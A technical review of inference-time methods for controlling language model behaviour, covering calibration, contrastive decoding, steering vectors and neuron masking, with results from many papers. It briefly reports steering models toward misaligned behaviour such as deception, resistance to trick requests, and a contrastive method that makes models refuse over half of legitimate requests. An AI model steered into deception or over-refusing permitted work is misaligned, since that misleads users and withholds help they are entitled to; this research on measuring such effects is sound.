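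Nadeem and colleagues criticise domain-context calibration for staying static across turns. This criticism applies when a developer estimates the bias once and keeps it, but the formulas don't require that. Zhao and colleagues define the bias relative to everything that precedes the question, so at turn 8 a developer can re-estimate it by putting "N/A" after the whole history. With the history in the key-value cache, this takes one short extra run of the model, or 20 for domain-context calibration. Sadrieh also notes that developers must re-estimate calibration parameters for each new setting.

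Zhou and colleagues propose a running estimate, but it averages over successive batches of questions under the same prompt. If a developer used it across turns, it would react slowly to a change in bias. After seven turns with a bias of 0.7/0.3 and one with 0.4/0.6, the running average is still about two-thirds to one-third, and the answer in the example is still "no", with a probability of about 0.71.

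With a fresh estimate, the risk is instead that calibration may remove the influence of information in the history that should affect the answer. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy at turn 3 and asks at turn 8 whether a certain cake is safe. Because of the allergy, the model may lean towards "no" even for a content-free question. Calibration would treat this lean as bias and push the answer towards "yes". Removing the influence of example order is safe when a model classifies film reviews, because the order is irrelevant to whether a review is positive, but much of what a user has said in a conversation is relevant to the next answer.

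### What is "sequential calibration"?

Nadeem and colleagues criticize "sequential calibration", among other things, but the term has no standard definition. They cite a review for it, Sun, Gaut and colleagues (2019). *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* lists seven debiasing methods in a table, none of them called calibration. The closest is "constraining predictions", one of two that don't require retraining.

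Nadeem and colleagues' other citations don't make the meaning clear either. In their introduction, the term appears in a list of methods followed by several references, including Fei and colleagues. Fei and colleagues' method, domain-context calibration, does correct probabilities, but only for one choice from a fixed set of answers, so it isn't sequential. Later, Nadeem and colleagues credit domain-context calibration to a paper whose title concerns jailbreak attacks, which are attempts to get round a model's safety training. They cite Fei and colleagues again as the source of the "output filtering" baseline in their fairness experiments.

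*Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method with a name similar to sequential calibration, called sequence likelihood calibration. It trains a model to give higher probability to outputs that resemble a reference text, which changes the weights, so it isn't an inference-time control. The criticism of sequential calibration therefore doesn't refer to any identifiable method, and the best way to assess it is to look at methods that do correct probabilities token by token.

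### Correcting every token

Zhao and colleagues also tried contextual calibration on tasks where GPT-3 wrote a short answer, such as the name of an airline. They corrected only the first token, because it largely determined the rest of the answer. This shortcut doesn't work for a reply of 200 tokens, because the first token determines little of what follows.

The simplest extension adds the same bias to the logits at every step. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) describes this as the per-token counterpart of correcting a fixed set of answers, although it uses random biases rather than fitted ones. The bias multiplies each token's probability by a factor that doesn't depend on the surrounding text, and the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1. So if a developer lowers the probability of "he" to reduce gender stereotypes about doctors, the model also becomes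 less likely to write "he" about a doctor the user has said is a man.

A better factor would depend on the text so far and on what is likely to follow. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) derives the exact factor for output that must satisfy a formal rule, such as a grammar. The factor for each candidate token is the probability that the model will produce valid text after choosing that token. Suppose the model gives two candidates a probability of 0.5 each, and would finish with valid text 10% of the time after one and 90% of the time after the other. The corrected probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. Software that blocks only tokens that are immediately invalid would leave both at 0.5.

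In principle, this correction gives exactly the right distribution over texts by changing only the output probabilities, without changing the model's activations. But the factor is hard to compute because it depends on everything the model might go on to write. *The Parser Already Knows* trains a small model to approximate it from the state of the software that checks the grammar, but no such software exists for a behaviour such as fairness or warmth.

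Small errors in the factor can also build up. If each token of a reply is 5% more likely than it should be, a reply of 200 tokens is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000, times too likely. Errors in even two tokens can change the output. *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) gives an example in which the correct output is "That's awesome". The model ranks the possible first words correctly but gives them the wrong probabilities, so "It's ok" becomes the most probable output overall.

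In practice the damage may be small when the answer is short. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) compared a rule that works token by token with a correction that takes more compute, which keeps several candidate answers and reweights them as the model generates them. This correction mostly changed the form of the answers and had little effect on how well the model did the task. The comparison covered only the answer that follows the model's reasoning, so it doesn't rule out larger errors in long replies.

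### Contrasting two prompts

Contrastive decoding corrects each token's probability by running a second model, or the same model with a different prompt, on the same text. The original version, from 2023, favours tokens to which a strong model gives a higher probability than a weak one does, which makes the text less generic. Classifier-free guidance, which Li and colleagues compared with split-softmax, works similarly.

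Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, use the idea to control how strongly a model follows its system prompt. At every token, they compute one set of logits with the developer's system prompt, $z^{\text{sys}}$, and another with a default prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant", $z^{\text{def}}$. They then exaggerate the difference:

$$p = \text{softmax}\left(z^{\text{sys}} + \lambda\,(z^{\text{sys}} - z^{\text{def}})\right)$$

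At $\lambda = 0$ the model behaves as usual, and a higher $\lambda$ makes it follow the prompt more strongly. In terms of probabilities, the formula multiplies $p^{\text{sys}}$ by $(p^{\text{sys}}/p^{\text{def}})^{\lambda}$, so it divides by a baseline, as calibration does. But here the baseline comes from a second prompt, and the software recomputes it at every token from all the text so far, so the correction changes with the text even though $\lambda$ is fixed.

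Suppose a developer asks the model to play a six-year-old, and a user asks for the melting point of iron. Suppose also that the exact temperature has a logit of 2 and "dunno" has a logit of 1 under the developer's prompt, compared with 4 and 0 under the default prompt. The persona makes "dunno" more likely, but only raises its probability to 27%. With $\lambda = 1$, the logits become 0 and 2, and the probability of "dunno" rises to 88%.

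Dong and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on tasks that ranged from following formatting rules to playing a weak student. The results for two of the models show both the gains and the costs:

| Test | Model | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows formatting rules | Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8% | 80.3% | 76.7% |
| Follows formatting rules | Qwen-2.5-14B | 66.9% | 68.0% | 61.0% |
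| Refuses off-topic requests | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% | 60.6% | 80.7% |
| Accepts on-topic requests | Llama-3.1-8B | 98.9% | 72.5% | 43.9% |
| Maths accuracy as a weak student (should be low) | Qwen-2.5-14B | 91.0% | 31.5% | 11.0% |
| Maths accuracy as a strong student (should be high) | Qwen-2.5-14B | 92.5% | 90.0% | 75.5% |

The method had its largest effects where the prompt conflicted with the model's training as a helpful assistant. Without the contrast, Qwen-2.5-14B solved 91% of the maths problems when told to play a weak student, and the contrast lowered this figure. The gains on formatting rules were smaller. Dong and colleagues report an average gain of 5.2 points at $\lambda = 1$, but their figures for the five models average 3.1 points, and more than half of that comes from Llama. At $\lambda = 2$, four of the five models followed the rules less well than they did without the contrast.

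The contrast also reduced sensitivity to the prompt's wording, the problem that calibration was meant to solve. Across five versions of the same formatting instructions, Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy ranged from 56.8% to 63.8% without the contrast and from 65.0% to 68.6% with it.

In the off-topic test, the system prompt restricted the model to one field, such as medicine, and the model was supposed to refuse everything else. The correction had a serious side effect, as acceptance of legitimate requests fell for all five models in Dong and colleagues' table, although they write that it stayed stable. At $\lambda = 2$, Llama refused more than half of the questions it should have answered.

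Replacing the default prompt with one that describes the unwanted behaviour, an "overly helpful assistant" that answers every question, reduced this problem but removed much of the resistance to manipulation. With this contrast at $\lambda = 2$, Llama accepted 97.1% of legitimate requests and refused 55.3% of ordinary off-topic ones. But it refused only 3.5% of off-topic requests written to trick it, against 30.4% with the default prompt as the contrast. The other four models refused these trick requests less often than they did without any contrast.

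Contrastive decoding roughly doubles the computation because the model has to process every token under both prompts. In a long conversation, it also needs a separate key-value cache for each system prompt. The method requires the full logits at every step, so a developer needs a model whose weights are available or the cooperation of the company that runs it. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, could calibrate GPT-3 through OpenAI's public interface in 2021.

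Dong and colleagues define their formula for a single user message. Over many turns, the correction may weaken as the prompt's effect does, because both runs read the same growing history and differ only in the system prompt at the top. Li and colleagues saw classifier-free guidance fade in this way. In Xiang's small models, a prompt's effect on the activations fell to about a quarter as the text became ten times as long. If the logits behave the same way, a developer would have to raise $\lambda$ about fourfold to keep the correction equally strong, but even $\lambda = 2$ was often too much in the tests on single messages.

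## How does a steering vector work, and how reliable is it?

Like contrastive decoding, a steering vector depends on comparing two kinds of text, but the developer makes the comparison only once, before the conversation starts. Even within a single answer, steering works well for some behaviours and inputs and badly for others.

### Building a vector

Suppose a developer wants a model to write formally. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built vectors for 36 writing traits of this kind, using a recipe that Anthropic's researchers had developed for "persona vectors":

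1. A strong language model writes instructions that ask for the trait, instructions that forbid it, and a set of ordinary questions, such as "What makes a good cup of coffee?"
2. The model that the developer wants to steer answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. A judge model scores the answers, and the developer discards those that didn't follow their instruction.
3. The developer runs the remaining answers through the model and records each answer token's activation at one layer.
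4. The developer averages the activations from the formal answers, averages those from the other answers, and subtracts the second average from the first.

If $h_i^{+}$ are the activations from the formal answers and $h_j^{-}$ those from the others, the steering vector and its use during generation are

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i^{+} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} h_j^{-}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

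where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the formal answers average (2, 1) and the others average (0, 1), then $v$ = (2, 0). At strength 1, a token with the activation (0.5, 3) moves to (2.5, 3). At strength 0.5 it moves only to (1.5, 3), and at strength −1 it moves to (−1.5, 3), away from formality. The second number never changes because the two sets of answers have the same average on it.

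Subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of answers share, such as English grammar or the subject of coffee. The method depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode many concepts as directions in activation space. It also depends on which activations the developer records. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) sorts earlier methods by whether they record activations from the prompt alone, the prompt with an answer, or the answer alone, and by whether they use the last token's activation or an average over all tokens.

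### Three ways to find a direction

Activation addition needs only one pair of prompts. Turner and colleagues pad the shorter prompt so that both have the same number of tokens, then subtract the activations position by position. They add the resulting short series of vectors to the activations of the user's prompt, starting at a chosen position. One of their pairs was "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". When they gave GPT-2-XL the opening "I went up to my friend and said", the steered model continued with a plan to discuss weddings on a show called Wedding Season. With only one pair, any unintended difference between the two prompts also goes into the vectors.

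Contrastive activation addition averages over many pairs, so accidental differences tend to cancel. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, describe a version that uses multiple-choice questions. Each question $x$ appears twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour ($y^+$) and once by the letter of the other answer ($y^-$). The vector is the average difference between the activations $a$ at the letter:

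$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in D}\left[a(x,y^{+}) - a(x,y^{-})\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of questions. They randomise which answer letter goes with the behaviour, since otherwise the vector could encode "A rather than B" instead of the behaviour.

A developer can also train a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates from an activation $h$ whether the text shows the behaviour. The probe's estimate is $\sigma(w\cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The developer then uses the learned weights $w$ as the steering vector. Inference-time intervention, a related method from 2023, uses probes to choose which attention heads to steer.

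A direction that separates two classes well may not be a good direction to push in. In the example above, suppose the two numbers have equal spread and a correlation of 0.8 within each set of answers. The best linear classifier then has weights proportional to (1, −0.8), because subtracting part of the second number removes noise from the first. Used as a steering vector, (1, −0.8) also pushes the second number down, even though that number was no lower in the formal answers.

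Test results partly support this. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that probes recognised concepts in text as accurately as difference-of-means vectors but scored less than half as high when used for steering. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that probes did much worse than difference of means on one of three small models and slightly better on the other two.

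### Choosing a layer

Developers usually find the best layer by trying several. Turner and colleagues added the wedding vector at each layer of GPT-2-XL in turn. It already had an effect at the first layer and worked best at the sixth, where over 90% of the texts mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. The effect declined at later layers.

Researchers tend to steer newer chat models near the middle layers. Tan and colleagues tried every layer and chose layer 13 of 32 in Llama-2-7B and layer 21 of 40 in Qwen-1.5-14B. The best layer hardly varied between behaviours. Middle layers probably work well because early layers have not yet computed abstract properties such as tone, while late layers leave little computation for the vector to influence. Wu and colleagues tested two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models and found that difference-of-means vectors worked better at the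 earlier layer in both models.

### Choosing a strength

A strength of 5 can be negligible in one model and destructive in another, because activations and vectors differ in length. On two of their three models, Fan and colleagues had to multiply probe vectors by about 20 times as much as difference-of-means vectors for a similar effect. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, avoid this problem by expressing strength as a fraction of the current activation's length:

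$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat v$$

where $\hat v$ is the vector scaled to length 1. The activation (0.5, 3) has a length of about 3.04, so at $\alpha = 0.5$ the method adds 1.52 along the first axis. The fraction has the same meaning at every layer and in every model, but the best value still differs between behaviours.

Subbiah and colleagues searched for the best layer and strength for each trait. They tried strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers, then steps of 0.1 around the best strength. They kept the combination that produced the strongest expression of the trait with an average coherence score of at least 75 out of 100.

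They needed this floor because too much strength damages the text. For example, two tokens might have activations (0.5, 3) and (0.5, −3), which point in nearly opposite directions. Adding the vector (2, 0) at strength 10 moves them to (20.5, 3) and (20.5, −3), which point in almost the same direction. Layers rescale the stream before using it, so direction matters more than length, and later layers receive nearly the same input for both tokens. The difference between the tokens is still there, but it is now tiny relative to the added vector. Strong steering also produces activations unlike any that the later layers received in training.

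Fan and colleagues asked a model what machine learning is and steered it towards using emojis. When the steering was too weak, the model gave an ordinary definition. At a suitable strength it added an emoji, and when the steering was too strong it wrote only a long row of emojis. As strength rises, the share of answers that lack the concept falls steadily and the share of broken answers rises, so the success rate goes up and then down. The range of strengths that works is wide for some concepts and very narrow for others.

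### Choosing the tokens

Developers also choose which tokens to steer. Turner and colleagues add the vector to only part of the prompt, and it affects later tokens through attention. Tan and colleagues add it at the last token position, and many recent methods add it to every token the model generates.

To imitate the uneven effect of a prompt, Heyman and Vandeputte train a small function that sets the strength for each token from its activation:

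$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w\cdot h + b)\,v$$

If $w\cdot h + b$ is negative, the vector has no effect on that token. One version trains $w$, $b$ and $v$ to bring the steered activations as close as possible to those that a successful prompt produces. The function can act at one layer or at all of them. It outperformed existing steering methods, especially when only highly coherent answers were counted.

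### The same vector can help one input and hurt another

Early work mostly reported average effects. In 2024, Tan and colleagues measured the effect on each input in Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions on topics such as narcissism, openness and willingness to accept correction. For each question, they computed the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer, at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They fitted a line through the results and called its slope the steerability. For example, if the difference rises from −1 at strength −1 to 3 at strength 1, the slope is 2.

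The slopes varied widely for every behaviour, and some behaviours hardly responded on average. On several question sets, nearly half of the inputs had a negative slope, which means that the vector pushed the model away from the intended answer. The average slope can still be positive in such cases. If half the inputs have a slope of 3 and half have a slope of −1, the average is 1, and the vector appears to work.

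Part of the variation came from the answer format. For some behaviours the vector had more effect when the intended answer was "A", and for others when it was "B" or "Yes", even though the questions used to build the vector were balanced. Output calibration can't correct this, because the bias is in the size of the vector's effect.

Tan and colleagues also changed the prompt after building the vector, such as by adding a system message that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer under the original prompt were mostly easy to steer under the new ones, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is inconvenient because developers mostly want steering for behaviour that a model doesn't already show.

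These models are now old, and choosing between two letters is a narrow test, but *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) still lists inconsistent and reversed effects on individual inputs among the method's main limitations. Average results are more encouraging. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested function vectors, which make a model carry out a task such as naming the category a word belongs to, on 12 tasks and six models. Steering raised mean accuracy by 25 to 41 percentage points, and mean accuracy fell below the unsteered level in at most 1% of cases. As the paper notes, steering could still have harmed results on many individual inputs.

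### Which behaviours respond to steering?

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours, using Llama 3.1 8B and always adding the vector at layer 15. A judge model rated how well each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100:

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
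| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They conclude that steering can strengthen a general tendency but can't supply knowledge. A model needs facts about Marie Curie's life to imitate her convincingly. Naming her in the prompt brings up those facts, but adding a single direction to every token does not.

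The result for public figures is more reliable than the rest of the ranking, which depends on how one chooses the strength. When Bas and Novak varied the strength from 1 to 20, public figures again did worst, but stock characters and style cues reached higher peaks than personality traits. Steering also made the answers much worse. On average, their relevance to the question was 44.0 out of 100, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models, and their coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88.

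Even among writing styles, Subbiah and colleagues found that some were much easier to steer than others. On both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the ten most steerable traits included bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions, and both formal and informal tone. The ten least steerable included rhyme, screenplay format, third-person narration and the style of a tweet. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, so a vector that pushes equally on every token is poorly suited to it.

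Fan and colleagues tested 150 concepts on 50 prompts, using models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. They left out cases where the unsteered answer already showed the concept. Steering succeeded in 7% to 15% of attempts for formatting concepts, such as emojis or capital letters, depending on the model and method. It succeeded in 13% to 30% for ways of responding, such as asking a clarifying question or giving a warning, and in 13% to 27% for topics and personas.

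These rates look much worse than those of Subbiah and colleagues, who found that some formatting traits were among the easiest to steer. But Fan and colleagues used smaller models and pooled results across a wide range of strengths, including many far too weak or too strong. A concept that steers well only within a narrow range of strengths therefore scores low.

### New tasks and several vectors at once

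A vector that works on the questions used to build it may not work on other tasks. Subbiah and colleagues built and tuned their vectors on short general questions, then tested them on writing summaries and emails. Many traits became weaker, especially in summaries, which are normally impersonal. Second-person narration and header structure transferred badly in both models, while tweet style became much stronger. But the two settings used different judges and scoring scales, so some of the apparent change may come from the measurement.

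Using several vectors together is harder still. When Subbiah and colleagues combined two traits, expression of the traits fell by 16 to 40 points out of 100 compared with using one vector, depending on the model and the combination method. Methods that kept each vector's tuned strength often produced incoherent text, with average coherence scores between 37 and 65. Scaling the vectors to equal length and averaging them gave coherence scores between 76 and 97, but one trait often dominated. With four traits on the summary and email tasks, most methods expressed the traits weakly or not at all.

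Some of this loss comes from the averaging itself, because each vector in an average of four contributes only a quarter of its original strength. If the four vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, their average has length 0.5, so the overall steering is weaker. This may explain why coherence rose as Subbiah and colleagues averaged more vectors. They suggest raising the strength to compensate, which would require retuning it for each number of traits.

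### Can a developer predict whether steering will work?

Across 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found no relationship between how well steering worked and how much the activations differed between the two sets of example texts (the correlation was −0.045). Using more examples did help. For a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples could be used at higher strengths before quality collapsed.

A model's existing ability at a task is a better predictor of whether steering will work. *Steerable but Not Decodable* found that accuracy without steering correlated strongly with steering success on the same task ($r$ = 0.72 to 0.87). In naming a word's category, steered accuracy was 90% for one base model and 9% for another. The paper concludes that function vectors redirect abilities a model already has, which fits what Bas and Novak found for public figures.

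Fan and colleagues tried to predict how well steering would work on each prompt from the start of the answer. They generated the first six tokens with steering, then ran the same tokens through the unsteered model. Any difference between the two sets of activations had to come from the vector. A classifier made of decision trees used this difference, measured at several layers, to predict whether the finished answer would be steered too weakly, successfully or too strongly. They trained the classifier on part of a collection of 1.4 million steered answers.

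For difference-of-means vectors, the classifier had an average F1 score of about 0.8 on concepts seen in training and 0.72 on new ones. It correctly identified 87% to 93% of the broken answers, but misclassified 20% to 37% of the successful ones as having too little steering. The direction the activations moved was more informative than the distance. The first two tokens provided over three-quarters of the useful information, so it is often possible to tell almost immediately how an answer will turn out.

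This means that finding a good strength takes much less computation. Fan and colleagues ranked the candidate strengths by predicted success and generated full answers for up to 20 of them, stopping at the first that worked. The search succeeded about 98% as often as trying every strength, while generating about 11% as many tokens. Nobody has shown that the same classifier works on much larger models.

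### Is steering better than a prompt?

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in January 2025, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models (2 and 9 billion parameters). The concepts came from a list of features that sparse autoencoders had found in the models. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many features. Each feature has its own direction, which a developer can use as a steering vector. In the test, a model had to follow an ordinary instruction while bringing in an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

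A judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the concept ($C$), relevance to the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{I}+\frac{1}{F}}$$

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and an answer with a zero on any of the three gets 0. A vector therefore can't score well by repeating the concept in broken text. These are the averages for several methods, along with how accurately each detects a concept in text (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance):

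| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, a vector learned by training | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting clearly outscored steering, even though Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 steering strengths for each concept. Prompting's score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the score for difference of means barely changed. However, AxBench covers a narrow range of steering, since most of its concepts are things to mention, which a prompt can simply name. Fan and colleagues did not use its concept list because many entries, such as "terms related to multi-layer structures or systems", are too specific for most prompts.

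Later work improved the steering scores. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) selected features by their effect on the output and nearly tripled the score of sparse autoencoders on the 9-billion-parameter model, but the result was still below 0.6, well short of prompting. In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), Jørgensen and Hansen brought sparse autoencoders close to LoRA by using labelled data to choose and name the features. Heyman and Vandeputte report that their best token-by-token method compares favourably with prompting on AxBench.

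A broader test in October 2026, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues), still favoured prompts. It compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models, measuring how strongly each expressed the target concept and how it affected fluency, knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following, bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. Some steering methods expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but all of these also had larger side effects overall. For example, the all-layer version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept score by 1.30 points on the larger model, with an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the other measures.

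For methods with adjustable strength, stronger steering generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. Yang and colleagues built the vectors in English and then tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The target concept often still appeared, but relevance and fluency suffered more. Steering remains useful when a developer wants a stronger effect than a prompt can produce and accepts the side effects. The comparison covered only two models from 2024, and a newer model might follow the prompt better or respond differently to the vector.

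### How a vector picks up unwanted features

A difference of means contains every average difference between the two sets of texts, including unwanted ones. Suppose that in the earlier example most of the formal answers were about law, the informal ones were about sport, and the second number reflects the topic. The averages might then be (2, 2) and (0, 1), which gives the vector (2, 1). Adding this vector makes the model more formal but also pushes it towards law. The developer has to use a higher strength to get the same increase in formality, or accept a weaker effect, and the push towards law can make answers less relevant.

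Xenos and colleagues designed contrastive covariance steering to filter out such features. It needs texts for several concepts besides the target. The method first averages the activations for each concept and then takes the average of those averages, $\mu_G$, as a common centre. The target's displacement from the centre is $\delta_t = \mu_t - \mu_G$. For each concept $c$, it also computes a scatter matrix, which records how far that concept's activations lie from the centre in every direction:

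$$S_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c}(h_{c,i}-\mu_G)(h_{c,i}-\mu_G)^{\top}$$

It then subtracts the average scatter of the other concepts from that of the target:

$$A_t = S_t - r\,\overline{S}_{\text{other}}$$

The number $r$ sets how heavily the method penalises directions that matter for other concepts. The $k$ leading eigenvectors of $A_t$ are the directions in which the target stands out most from the rest. With these as the columns of a matrix $W_t$, the steering vector is

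$$v_t = W_t W_t^{\top}\delta_t$$

which keeps only the part of the displacement that lies along those directions.

For example, suppose the displacement is (2, 1), the topic is again on the second axis, and the scatter matrices are diagonal. Along the first axis, the target's scatter is 8 and the other concepts' average is 2. Along the second, the figures are 3 and 7, because texts about every concept vary in topic. With $r = 1$, the differences are 8 − 2 = 6 and 3 − 7 = −4. If the method keeps one direction, it keeps the first axis, and the vector becomes (2, 0).

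To test whether this works in a real model, Xenos and colleagues took ten AxBench concepts and grouped the instructions into five topics. They then built vectors from two equally large sets of examples, one balanced and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. On AxBench's scale, the unprojected vector, $\delta_t$, scored 0.565 when built from the balanced set and 0.306 when built from the skewed one, a loss of 46%. The projected vector scored 0.543 when built from the skewed set, which was 88% of its score with the balanced set.

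The geometry fits the explanation. With skewed data, the unprojected vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, so about 72% of its squared length (0.849²) lay along that direction. The projected vector's cosine similarity was only 0.071. Using the topic labels to delete the topic direction exactly from the unprojected vector gave a benchmark score of 0.583. The projection came close to this score without any topic labels.

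The test is small, and its planted feature is well suited to removal by this method because texts about other concepts also vary in topic. The filter has no basis for removing a feature that only the target texts have. For example, if every formal answer were long and all the other texts were equally short, the filter would keep length as part of formality.

On ordinary data, the method scored higher than six other steering methods on all three models and all four benchmarks that Xenos and colleagues tried. In a blind study, 23 people rated 296 answers and ranked the five methods included in the same order as the judge model. The results for Gemma-2-9B are typical:

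| Test | No steering | Prompting | Difference of means | Contrastive covariance steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench concepts (0–2) | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Emotions (0–100) | 23.2 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 89.4 |
| Personality traits (0–100) | 60.7 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| Truthful and informative answers (0–100) | 79.5 | 71.9 | 84.8 | 92.2 |

Prompting still does better than the filtered vector on AxBench, where the model has to bring in a named topic. The filtered vector does better on emotions, personality and truthfulness, which agrees with Bas and Novak's finding that steering suits general tendencies. Its effect also lasted better than those of the other vectors in a 20-turn test. But Xenos and colleagues tuned the vector's settings separately for each target, and for the emotion and personality tests they reported the strongest effect among settings that kept the text fluent and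 on task. The prompt was a short instruction of the form "Focus on incorporating {concept} throughout your responses", with no comparable tuning. Tuning the prompt as carefully might narrow the gap.

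## What happens when neurons are switched off?

Neuron masking damps only the neurons that seem to produce a behaviour, whereas a steering vector shifts a token's whole residual stream. Nadeem and colleagues favour masking for its transparency but object to fixed masks. Whether or not the mask is fixed, the developer first has to find the right neurons.

### Linking a neuron to a behaviour

The cheapest approach compares activations on two sets of text. Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, wrote 70 pairs of English prompts that differ only in one demographic word, such as "old" or "young" in a sentence about a neighbour who knocks on the door. For each neuron $u$, they average its activation over the tokens of each prompt, which gives $\bar n_u$, and then average the absolute difference over all the pairs $P$ in a category:

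$$\text{score}_u = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\left|\,\bar n_u(p_1)-\bar n_u(p_2)\,\right|$$

Scoring neurons by how strongly they react to a word takes only forward passes, but a neuron with a high score may have no effect on the answer, or the opposite effect from the one the developer expects. Suppose two neurons both score high, but one raises the rate of stereotyped answers by 5 points and the other lowers it by 4. Silencing both reduces the rate by 1 point, and silencing only the second increases it by 4.

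Martra and colleagues zeroed the neurons they had identified, which in Llama-3.2-1B meant at most 40 of about 131,000 feed-forward neurons. The model kept an average of 99.49% of its performance on tests of reasoning and general knowledge. The answers to questions about demographic groups changed, but bias rose in some cases and fell in others, and the direction could reverse as they zeroed more neurons. They tested only small models, with up to 3 billion parameters.

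Gradient attribution measures a neuron's effect on the output instead. Let $F$ be a number computed from the output, such as the probability of a stereotyped answer. The gradient $\partial F/\partial n_u$ is the rate at which $F$ changes with the neuron's activation, and multiplying it by the activation estimates how much the neuron contributes to $F$. The estimate fails when the effect has levelled off. Suppose $F$ rises from 0 to 1 as the activation rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. A neuron with an activation of 4 has a gradient of 0, so its estimated contribution is 0, although silencing it would lower $F$ from 1 to 0.

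Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient over the whole path from zero to the actual activation:

$$\text{IG}_u = n_u\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial n_u}\bigg|_{s\,n_u} ds$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first quarter of the path and 0 for the rest, so the result is 4 × 0.25 = 1, which is correct. The software approximates the integral by running a backward pass at each of several points. The result keeps its sign, unlike Martra and colleagues' score. Martra and colleagues describe earlier work that applied integrated gradients to BERT, an older family of language models, and found one to three neurons behind each stereotyped association. Setting those neurons to zero made the model consistently less confident in the stereotype. Martra and colleagues attribute the difference from their own mixed results to the missing sign in their score.

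Researchers can test a list of neurons, however the list was produced, by changing the neurons' activations and observing the model's behaviour. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) sets activations to zero or doubles them. If a neuron helps with a task, silencing it should lower the score and doubling its activation should raise it. The paper's framework also looks for neurons that hinder the task, and silences these while doubling the activations of the helpful ones.

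### Deleted, zeroed or damped

Deleting a neuron's weights switches it off and makes the model smaller. Martra and colleagues instead set the relevant rows and columns of the weights to zero, which keeps the model the same size but still overwrites the original values. A run-time gate fixed at zero gives the same output but leaves the weights intact, so the developer can remove the gate at any time.

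A static mask can still be reversible. In their pruning baseline, Nadeem and colleagues select the highest-ranked neurons once and suppress them at every step of every turn. The mask does not change with the context, but a developer could still remove it partway through a conversation.

Masks can also be partial. *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) reduces each neuron's activation in proportion to how well the neuron distinguishes toxic sentences from harmless ones. A neuron no better than chance keeps its full activation, a perfect detector loses all of it, and a neuron halfway between keeps half. This spares neurons that are only loosely connected with toxicity, but the settings still don't depend on the conversation.

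### Why a fixed mask affects other abilities

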